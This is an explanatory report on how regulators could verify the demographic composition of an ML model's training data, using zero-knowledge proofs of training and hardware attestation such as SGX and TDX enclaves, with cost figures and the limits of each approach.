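2a + c = 2c × b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c

For 7 ÷ 4, b is 2 and r is 2, because 14 + 4 = 16 + 2. An earlier system for proving a model's outputs rounded down instead. The errors from rounding down matter more in training, because training consists of many tiny adjustments. Even when one image network was only being run, not trained, rounding down cut its accuracy from 70% to 59%.

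The company encodes the grid as polynomials in such a way that a broken rule anywhere makes two polynomials differ when they should be equal. Different polynomials agree at very few points, so comparing them at random points almost certainly exposes the error. Because the regulator doesn't have to check every cell, it can verify in milliseconds a proof that took the company minutes to produce. HOLMES uses the same idea to compare two copies of a dataset.

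### The share of women as an audit question

Suppose the X-ray company has n scans and records each patient's sex as s, with 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The regulator accepts 40 to 60% women, so its question is

F = 1 if 4n ≤ 10 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ≤ 6n, and 0 otherwise

The factor of ten keeps every term a whole number. If 4,800 of 10,000 scans came from women, the middle term is 48,000, which lies between 40,000 and 60,000, so the answer is 1. The question should also require s × (s − 1) to be zero for every scan, so that the company can't record one patient as 3,000 women.

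To prove the first inequality, the company shows that 48,000 − 40,000 falls in a range of small non-negative numbers. With only 2,000 women's scans, the difference would be −20,000. The proof works modulo a very large prime, so −20,000 becomes an enormous number outside the range.

Completeness, one of the three standard guarantees of a zero-knowledge proof, means that a company whose training set is 48% women can always produce a proof that the regulator accepts, so the false reject rate is zero.

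Soundness means that a company whose training data is 20% women can't feasibly compute a valid proof of a false claim about that share. A training run needs a great many proofs, and forging one would be enough to cheat. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculate that a run with millions of steps still has about 100 bits of security, so cheating would take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

Zero knowledge means that the regulator learns that the answer is 1, but doesn't learn whether the share is 41% or 59%, or anything about any patient. How well this protects the company depends on the questions asked. A series of narrower questions would reveal the share, and an auditor could send a function that outputs the training data. The company can refuse to answer, so the two sides have to agree on which questions are fair.

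### No outside servers and no visible weights

With ZkAudit, the scans never leave the company, so patients don't have to trust any server operators. The regulator receives only a commitment to the model's weights, so it can't search the weights themselves for traces of individual patients.

People who took no part in the audit, such as a hospital, a foreign regulator or a journalist, can also download the proof and repeat the check. If they relied on the secret-sharing attestation instead, they would have to trust the regulator and both server operators.

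The version of ZkAudit that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested depends on public random parameters that more than 75 participants created together, and it is secure if at least one of them was honest. A variant that doesn't need this joint setup produces larger proofs.

The proofs still reveal the model's architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of its layers, and the published lists reveal the number of records and training steps. The regulator also has to know the training settings, as it does with secret sharing. A company that regards its architecture as a trade secret might object. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, there are ways to hide the architecture when proving a model's outputs, but stronger privacy usually makes proofs require more computation.

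The commitment also links the proof to the model the company deploys. If the company gives hospitals the weights, the hospitals can check them against the commitment and don't need a fidelity check. If it offers the model only as an online service, each answer would need its own proof that it came from the committed weights. According to the survey, producing such a proof takes orders of magnitude longer than computing the answer.

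### What ZkAudit costs

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on versions of MobileNet v2, a small image network with about 3.5 million weights. They fine-tuned them to recognise skin diseases, flowers and cars, using between 1,020 and 15,557 images. They also trained a small recommender system on about 900,000 film ratings. Using whole-number arithmetic lowered the image models' accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

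Proving one training step on a single image took 48 to 328 seconds for the full-size network, depending on numerical precision. For the recommender, proving a step on one example took 3 to 24 seconds. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds or less, and the image proofs were only 9 kB.

Training on 3,600 scans for 100 passes means 360,000 image steps, which would take one machine between six and a half months and nearly four years to prove. The company knows the weights before and after each step, so it can prove the steps in parallel on many machines. At the $1.29 an hour that the researchers paid for their machine, the proof would cost roughly $6,000 to $42,000. A company that trained only a small network on top of extracted features, as in the experiments by Duddu and colleagues, should pay much less.

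The researchers trained the models in full but estimated the cost of the proofs for whole training runs. The lowest estimate for a model within one percentage point of normal accuracy was $282.

They put a demographic audit at $108, or about ten cents an image. This appears to cover only the audit, not the proof of training. Most of it presumably pays for running a network inside the proof to classify each image by group. They ran the test on photos of flowers, so it measures the cost of the calculation, not how accurately a network can sort people into groups. If the company has already recorded each patient's sex, the proof needs no such network and should be much cheaper.

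Secret sharing can cost far more than ZkAudit for larger networks. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculate that training an eight-layer image network with a protocol that withstands cheating could require sending 5 petabytes of data, for which a cloud provider would charge $450,000. For another image network, they estimate that ZkAudit would cost $2,417 and the bandwidth for a semi-honest protocol would cost $475,234. ZkAudit's advantage depends on the network's size, however. At the same price per gigabyte, the largest transfer in the experiments by Duddu and colleagues, 1,438 GB, would cost about $130.

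### From logistic regression to deep networks

Researchers first tested such proofs on very simple models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues defined a zero-knowledge proof of training and tried it on logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a model with about 1,000 weights, the commitment took an hour, the proof took another ten minutes, and the proof was 350 MB.

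A year later, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to an image network with 10 million weights. Each gradient step, meaning one adjustment of the weights, took about 15 minutes to prove, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 102 days. The system combines the proofs of successive steps, and verification takes only 0.13 seconds. ZkAudit, from the same year, added support for softmax, the function that most classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities.

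Because these proofs require so much computation, there is interest in secure hardware as a less demanding substitute, and newer cryptographic systems take on a smaller task than proving every update to a large network.

### Fine-tuning with quotas

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, prove only the fine-tuning of a language model, and only for a method called LoRA. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed. For each selected layer, it trains two narrow matrices and adds their product to the layer's weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8, where the narrow side of each matrix is 8, the company trains only 65,536 numbers for it.

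The proof shows that each batch of examples came from the committed dataset and that each update followed the declared training method, within stated tolerances. It also shows that training stayed within quotas on the number of examples used from each category in one pass.

The quotas are upper limits, but they can also enforce a minimum. Suppose one pass uses 10,000 patient dialogues, and every patient is recorded as a woman or a man. If each sex is limited to 6,000 dialogues, women must account for between 40% and 60% of the total. If some patients' sex is unclear, those dialogues need a limit too. A limit of 500 lowers the guaranteed minimum for women to 35%.

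A quota applies to the examples the model learned from. Otherwise, a company could commit to a balanced dataset and then train mostly on the men's half. ZkAudit deals with the same problem by fixing the order in which training goes through the whole dataset.

Proving one step reportedly took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with several large graphics processors. The final proof was about 4 MB, and anyone could check it in under 0.2 seconds.

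There are reasons to doubt these times. The paper doesn't name the base model or give its size. By default, each step covers 64 examples of up to 2,048 tokens and includes calculating the updates. Yet the proof takes less than half as long as Liang and colleagues need to prove that a model with over a billion weights processed a single text of 512 tokens. This would be surprising unless the base model was very small. The step counts are also inconsistent. A pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes about 3,100 steps, but the paper describes the proof for one pass as covering 10,000.

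Even if the times are right, the proof covers only the fine-tuning data. A regulator could verify that the fine-tuning set is balanced and still know nothing about the data used to train the base model, whose biases can survive fine-tuning.

### Boosted decision trees

*ZKBoost* provides proofs for XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost is popular for tables of records, such as those used in credit scoring.

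The proof shows that the committed model is exactly what the training algorithm produces from the committed data. The algorithm is a fixed-point version of XGBoost, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary XGBoost's.

The prover already has the finished trees, so it proves that each one is correct instead of repeating the training inside the proof. It shows which leaf each record ends up in, adds up the records' error statistics from the leaves to the root, and shows that no other split at any branch would have scored better. Starting from finished trees also lets it prove them in parallel.

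For a model with 100 trees, each five levels deep, the proof took 19 minutes on 569 breast cancer records and 22 minutes on records of about 30,000 credit card customers. The proof for the largest dataset, on forest land, took 53 minutes. Over a slower network, the proofs took between 32 and 93 minutes. The number of trees affects the time much more than the number of records, so this approach suits large tables.

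However, the two sides have to exchange messages throughout, totalling between 52 and 154 GB in these tests. Only the verifier who took part can rely on the result, so a bank's customers would have to trust the regulator that ran the check. A proof that anyone could recheck would take longer to produce.

*ZKBoost* does not prove any group's share of the training data, but the company could add a count over the same committed records, though only if the commitment and the count use compatible cryptography.

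The paper also identifies gaps in earlier proofs of training and of model outputs. Some of these proofs let numbers exceed the modulus undetected, which could allow a dishonest prover to depart from the correct calculation. A regulator would therefore be wise to have experts review the proof software before relying on it.

### A proof about the finished weights

zkLLMPoT, the system by Liang and colleagues, is the newest and handles by far the largest models. Its name is short for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but it doesn't prove any training step. It proves the loss of the finished model on texts that the auditor chooses.

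The auditor first decides what to measure and what range of results is acceptable. The trainer then commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the test texts only after that commitment. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights give the reported loss. The computation required does not depend on the length of the original training run.

A proof for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The company must also compute a commitment once per model, which took two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. The researchers timed the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers of the right dimensions, and added up the results, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

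A proof of the model's loss on the auditor's texts isn't enough to establish the composition of the training data, because the statement being proved doesn't involve that data. A model trained on dialogues with 30% women could have the same loss on those texts as one trained on dialogues with 50%. The proof would also be valid however the company obtained the weights.

An auditor could prove the loss on women's dialogues and on men's separately, then compare the gap with those of shadow models trained on known mixes. This would still be distribution inference, with the same errors, but unlike with query-only inference, the auditor would know that the scores came from the committed model. If each dialogue needed a separate 50-second proof, 1,000 dialogues would take about 14 hours.

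The table compares the systems. The times are not for equal amounts of work.

| System | Model | What the time covers | Time to produce the proof | Can it support a claim about a group's share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | Whole training run | 10 minutes | Yes, with an added count |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024 | Image network, 10 million weights | One gradient step | 15 minutes | Yes, with an added count |
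| ZkAudit, 2024 | Image network, 3.5 million weights | One step on one image | 48 to 328 seconds | Yes, as an audit question |
| Akgül and colleagues, 2025 | Language model of unstated size | One fine-tuning step | 17 to 31 seconds | Yes, for the fine-tuning data |
| *ZKBoost*, 2026 | 100 decision trees | Whole training run | 19 to 53 minutes | Yes, with an added count |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Language models, 1.1 to 13 billion weights | Loss on 512 tokens | 41 to 131 seconds | No |

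### When a valid certificate misleads

A proof can be mathematically valid and still mislead a regulator about how the model will behave. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines nine published schemes for certifying properties such as accuracy, fairness and differential privacy without revealing the model. It judges six to be at least partly vulnerable, in some cases because the papers proposing them left out details or suggested using public test data.

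These schemes rely on an unstated assumption that a result on the audit data will hold for new data from the same source. When the company knows the audit data in advance, that assumption can fail badly, even though the cryptography works as intended. In one experiment, a model with a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy was right less than 30% of the time on fresh data. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not expose the problem.

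The finding affects a claim about composition less directly. If the regulator asks whether 40 to 60% of the committed records carry the label "woman", the answer only has to hold for those records. But the proof uses the records as the company supplies them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list manipulated data as a limitation of ZkAudit, and a regulator worried about it would again need authentic inputs, such as signed scans.

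The finding matters more if the regulator also tests whether the X-ray model works equally well for women and men. Luck and colleagues recommend test data that are independent of both the model and its training data. The regulator should therefore draw the test scans only after the company has committed to its weights, as zkLLMPoT does with its texts. It should also draw new scans for each audit, because a company that has learned much of a test set in one audit could prepare its next model for those scans.

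## Measurements signed by secure hardware

Cryptographic proofs of training are slow because they turn every calculation into a much longer one. A trusted execution environment instead runs ordinary training software in an isolated part of a processor and signs the result. The regulator checks only the signature, so it has to trust the chip and its maker.

### How a chip signs a statement

*Laminator* uses Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which let a program create an enclave, a region of memory that no other software on the computer, including the operating system, can read or change. This matters because the company under audit controls the operating system. *Laminator* produces a signed statement in four steps.

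1. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the code loaded into it.
2. The code does its work, such as counting the women in a dataset, and hands over the result.
3. The hardware combines the code's hash and the result in a statement called a quote, and signs it with a key that the company can't read.
4. The verifier uses Intel's certificates to check that the key belongs to a genuine Intel chip. It then compares the code's hash with the hash of the program it has approved.

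Asokan's slide presentation *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes a quote as a certificate that something came from software with a certain hash. If the company changes one line of the counting program, the hash changes and the regulator rejects the quote. In Laminator, the hash also covers the standard machine-learning libraries that the program uses.

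The verifier needs no special hardware and, as with ZkAudit's proofs, anyone can check the same quote.

### From a count to a trained model

Suppose the X-ray company has 10,000 scans, 4,800 of them from women. One enclave reads the scans, hashes them, runs the counting code and signs the statement "dataset 7c41 is 48% women", where 7c41 is the hash, shortened here. A second enclave reads the scans, hashes them again and trains the model. It signs the statement "model e09b came from dataset 7c41", along with hashes of the model's architecture and training settings.

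The regulator checks that both statements contain the same dataset hash, without seeing the scans or the weights. If the company had counted a balanced selection and trained on the full collection, the hashes would differ. Any hospital that buys the model can hash its copy and compare the result with e09b, so nobody has to judge whether two models are similar enough.

The regulator sees the exact share, whereas a zero-knowledge proof can reveal only whether the share is within the acceptance window. A company that objects to revealing the exact share could ask the regulator to approve a program that outputs only yes or no.

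The company must do the training inside the enclave. If it has already trained its model on ordinary machines, it has to train a new one to get a statement. The enclave also counts whatever labels the company supplies, so the regulator still needs evidence that the inputs are authentic. Laminator can combine its statements with certificates from trusted organisations about facts that no program can compute, such as where a dataset came from.

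### Laminator's property cards

Many developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training, performance and limits, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. Readers have to trust that both are accurate. Laminator fills in such cards with signed results and adds a third kind, the inference card, which shows that a given output came from a given model and input. It calls all three kinds "property cards".

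A datasheet can state the share of one group, the shares of several groups, or a group's share among records with a particular label. The last could show that women make up only a small part of the high-income class in an income dataset. A model card can include the proof of training and the model's accuracy, fairness and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, each measured on a test set that the card identifies by its hash. Developers can add other properties by writing a Python script, but someone the verifier trusts must certify it.

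The table shows how much time the hashing and signing added.

| Task | Data | Time without hashing and signing | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting by race and sex | 24,000 census records | 10 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Counting by race and sex | 11,852 face photos | 54 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Training a network with 12,290 weights | Census records | 11 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Training a network with 14.7 million weights | Face photos | 10.7 hours | 1.4 seconds |
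| Training a network with 2 million weights | 37,500 film reviews | 59 hours | 0.1 seconds |

These additions are at most about 2%, but they exclude the overhead of SGX itself, since both sets of times come from inside an enclave. An earlier experiment gives some idea of the start-up time. *ML Property Attestation using TEEs*, a poster by Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues for a 2024 security conference, reports that the enclave took 37 seconds to start before a training run of about nine minutes.

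Even so, secure hardware is far faster than cryptographic proof. In Laminator, a network with 9.2 million weights took about 0.16 seconds per face photo in each pass, while ZkAudit needed at least 48 seconds to prove one step on one image for a smaller network.

Signing every answer from an online model adds more time relative to the computation itself. For the smallest census model, computing an answer took under a millisecond and getting a quote for it took 29 milliseconds. The enclave can sign answers faster if it creates its own signing key, has the hardware certify that key once, and signs each answer with it. *Laminator* reports an overhead of 0.17 to 1.17% for this method, but the timings in the same table imply 17 to 117%. For the smallest model, signing added 0.88 milliseconds to a 0.75-millisecond task.

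### Data that stays on an untrusted disk

SGX was a poor fit for language models, which need graphics processors and often train on more data than protected memory can hold. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such models. It combines Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect a whole virtual machine instead of one program, with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor that has its own protected mode. The H100 signs a statement about its configuration, and the TDX quote incorporates that statement. The regulator therefore has to check evidence from both manufacturers.

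The training data are harder to verify. Training software usually leaves a large dataset on a disk that the company controls and fetches records in random order as it needs them. Even if the protected machine hashed the whole dataset before training, the company could swap records afterwards, and the model would learn from data that the hash doesn't cover.

PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the training software reads it. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every random order, so the regulator would have nothing to compare it with. An incremental multiset hash avoids this by multiplying:

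hash of dataset = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n), modulo a large prime

Here h turns a record and its position in the dataset into a number. Suppose three records give 7, 20 and 33, and the prime is 101. Their product is 4,620, which has a remainder of 75 when divided by 101, and multiplying them in any order gives the same result. If the company replaces the third record with one that gives 50, the remainder becomes 31, and the regulator notices the mismatch. The real system uses a prime of 2,048 binary digits, which makes it infeasible to find substitute records that give the right product. It needs to store only the running product, however large the dataset is.

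The positions also guard against reordering. Whoever controls the disk could make it return record 9 when the software asks for record 2, and return record 2 later. Without the positions, this swap would not change the product, even though the order of the training records can affect how fair a model is.

The method works only if the software reads every record exactly once. For training on part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that can confirm a single record, though each lookup takes more work as the dataset grows.

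### Four linked statements

Two statements were enough for the X-rays, but a language model's data usually changes between the count and the training. Software cleans the text, splits it into tokens and joins short pieces together. The count may also use an ordinary hash while the training uses the multiset hash. PAL\*M closes these gaps with two more statements, which gives a chain of four:

1. The count links the group's share to the ordinary hash of the original data.
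2. The preprocessing statement links that hash to the hash of the processed data.
3. The binding statement shows that the ordinary hash and the multiset hash of the processed data describe the same records.
4. The proof of training links the multiset hash to the finished model.

A regulator should look closely at the second link. Preprocessing often discards records, for example because they are corrupted or too short. If it dropped half of the women's dialogues, all four statements could be true even though the model learned from an unbalanced set. The regulator could inspect the preprocessing code or insist on a count after the last step that removes records.

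For fine-tuning, the statement also includes the hash of the model the company started from. The statement does not describe that model's training data unless the model's developer has also supplied a chain.

### What the larger system costs

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on BookCorpus, which consists of about 74 million short pieces of text from unpublished novels. They also fine-tuned three newer models on 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The table shows the times with the dataset on disk.

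| Task | Without measurement | With measurement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing an attribute's distribution in BookCorpus | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 362 minutes | 370 minutes | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini | 168 minutes | 170 minutes | 1.4% |

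The paper itself gives lower figures for some of these tasks, such as 42.5% for the first, because it divides the added time by the total time instead of by the time without measurement. Like the SGX comparison, this one leaves out the time added by running inside protected hardware.

Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds regardless of the task. Processing a record takes under 4 milliseconds when the software only computes a distribution, but 200 to 380 milliseconds when it fine-tunes a model, so the relative overhead is by far the largest for computing a distribution. However, the company has to compute the distribution only once per dataset and can reuse the result for every model it trains on those records.

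The multiset hash is often unnecessary because the whole dataset fits in the protected machine's memory and can be hashed once. BookCorpus was 5.5 GB, and the machine had 128 GB of memory. When the researchers loaded and hashed the dataset this way, measurement added about four seconds to the 339 minutes. A hospital's collection of patient dialogues would probably fit too.

A version of the multiset hash based on elliptic curves cut hashing time by 47%. But its running time depends on the data and could reveal something about private records, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend it only for public datasets.

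None of these tests counted a demographic group. The paper's examples of attributes are word lengths and word frequencies, which a program can compute directly from the text. To count female patients in medical dialogues, the company would need a label for each patient or a second model to assign one. The hardware could run that model and sign the total, but the signature would not show how often the labels were wrong.

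The prototype also runs on one processor and one graphics card, and the model's weights must fit in the card's 94 GB of memory. Large commercial models train on many machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues expect that each machine could hash its own part of the data and that the results could be multiplied together, but they leave proofs of such training to later work.

### Why the researchers turned to hardware

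Duddu and colleagues considered trusted hardware for their original attestation but rejected it for two reasons. Every prover and the verifier would need the right equipment, and the hardware could be vulnerable to side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing or power use that can reveal secrets inside the chip. Both objections remained in the April 2024 version. That same year, Duddu and Asokan co-wrote *Laminator*, which uses trusted hardware.

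They had reason to reconsider because, in their own results, the classifier that reads weights made too many mistakes and secret sharing required a slow new training run for each attestation. They considered zero-knowledge proofs too slow and too limited in the properties they could cover. According to the 2024 poster, new Intel processors had meanwhile made it practical to train complex models inside an enclave.

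The objection that this approach is hard to deploy has become much weaker. The verifier only has to check signatures, and a company without suitable machines can rent graphics processors with a protected mode from Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. The company still has to move its training onto that hardware.

The objection about side channels remains. *Laminator* leaves the problem to chip makers, and *PAL\*M* treats defences against it as a separate subject. Asokan lists side channels first among the limitations of both systems, but points to research on processor designs that would resist them.

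### What the regulator has to trust

The regulator first has to trust the manufacturer. Intel certifies the keys that sign the quotes, so if it certified a false key, by mistake or under pressure from a government, whoever held that key could sign anything. With PAL\*M, the same applies to NVIDIA. The regulator also depends on both companies for the reference values that show what a correctly configured machine looks like.

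The chip must also keep its key secret. Anyone who extracted the key could sign a statement that a dataset is 50% women without counting the records. A flaw in a zero-knowledge proof system can be just as serious. But outside experts can examine that system's mathematics and software, while much of a chip's design is secret.

People usually use this hardware to protect their data from the owner of a rented machine. Physical access is a particular worry in an attestation because the company that would gain from a false statement may own the machine and could tamper with it in private. *PAL\*M* excludes physical attacks from its guarantees, although it cites research in which such attacks succeeded.

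The regulator could require the company to train at a cloud provider that has no stake in the result. This would keep the company away from the chip, but a side channel could then expose patients' scans to the provider. Such a leak matters less if the company trains on its own machine, because it already has the scans.

Finally, the regulator has to trust the code. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show that the program counts correctly, so someone has to read the code. Laminator's prototype hard-codes the list of approved programs in the verifier's software. A working system would need an organisation to review each program, and to review it again whenever a library changes, because every update produces a new hash.

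Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to prove that nobody can forge or replay the messages in their system undetected. The proof assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe.

### What can change after the measurement

The processor hashes the program when it loads, and the quote reports that hash even if something later alters the program's behaviour. A master's thesis supervised by Asokan at the University of Waterloo, *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems* (Chantasantitam, 2026), identifies this as a weakness of both systems. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the approved software could load a different model or corrupt the weights in memory without changing the hash in the quote. Widely used machine-learning libraries have had such flaws.

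The thesis proposes a system called EVOLVE, which Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) describe further in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*. A tool first rewrites the program so that a small monitor checks any attempt to write to protected data and any jump to an address computed at run time. The monitor keeps a flag at 1 as long as only the requested operation has touched the output, and changes it to 0 after any violation. The hardware then signs the flag together with hashes of the input and output, so a verifier who sees a 0 knows not to rely on the result.

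With the monitor, a decision tree took on average 1.07 times as long to answer a request, and a small neural network took 2.13 times as long. The prototype is meant for services that choose among several models, where a customer may want proof that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper one. Its timings don't cover training or counting records. If training slowed down as much as the neural network did, the 10.7-hour run on face photos would take about 23 hours. EVOLVE doesn't cover side channels or physical attacks, so a regulator who used it would still have to trust the chip.
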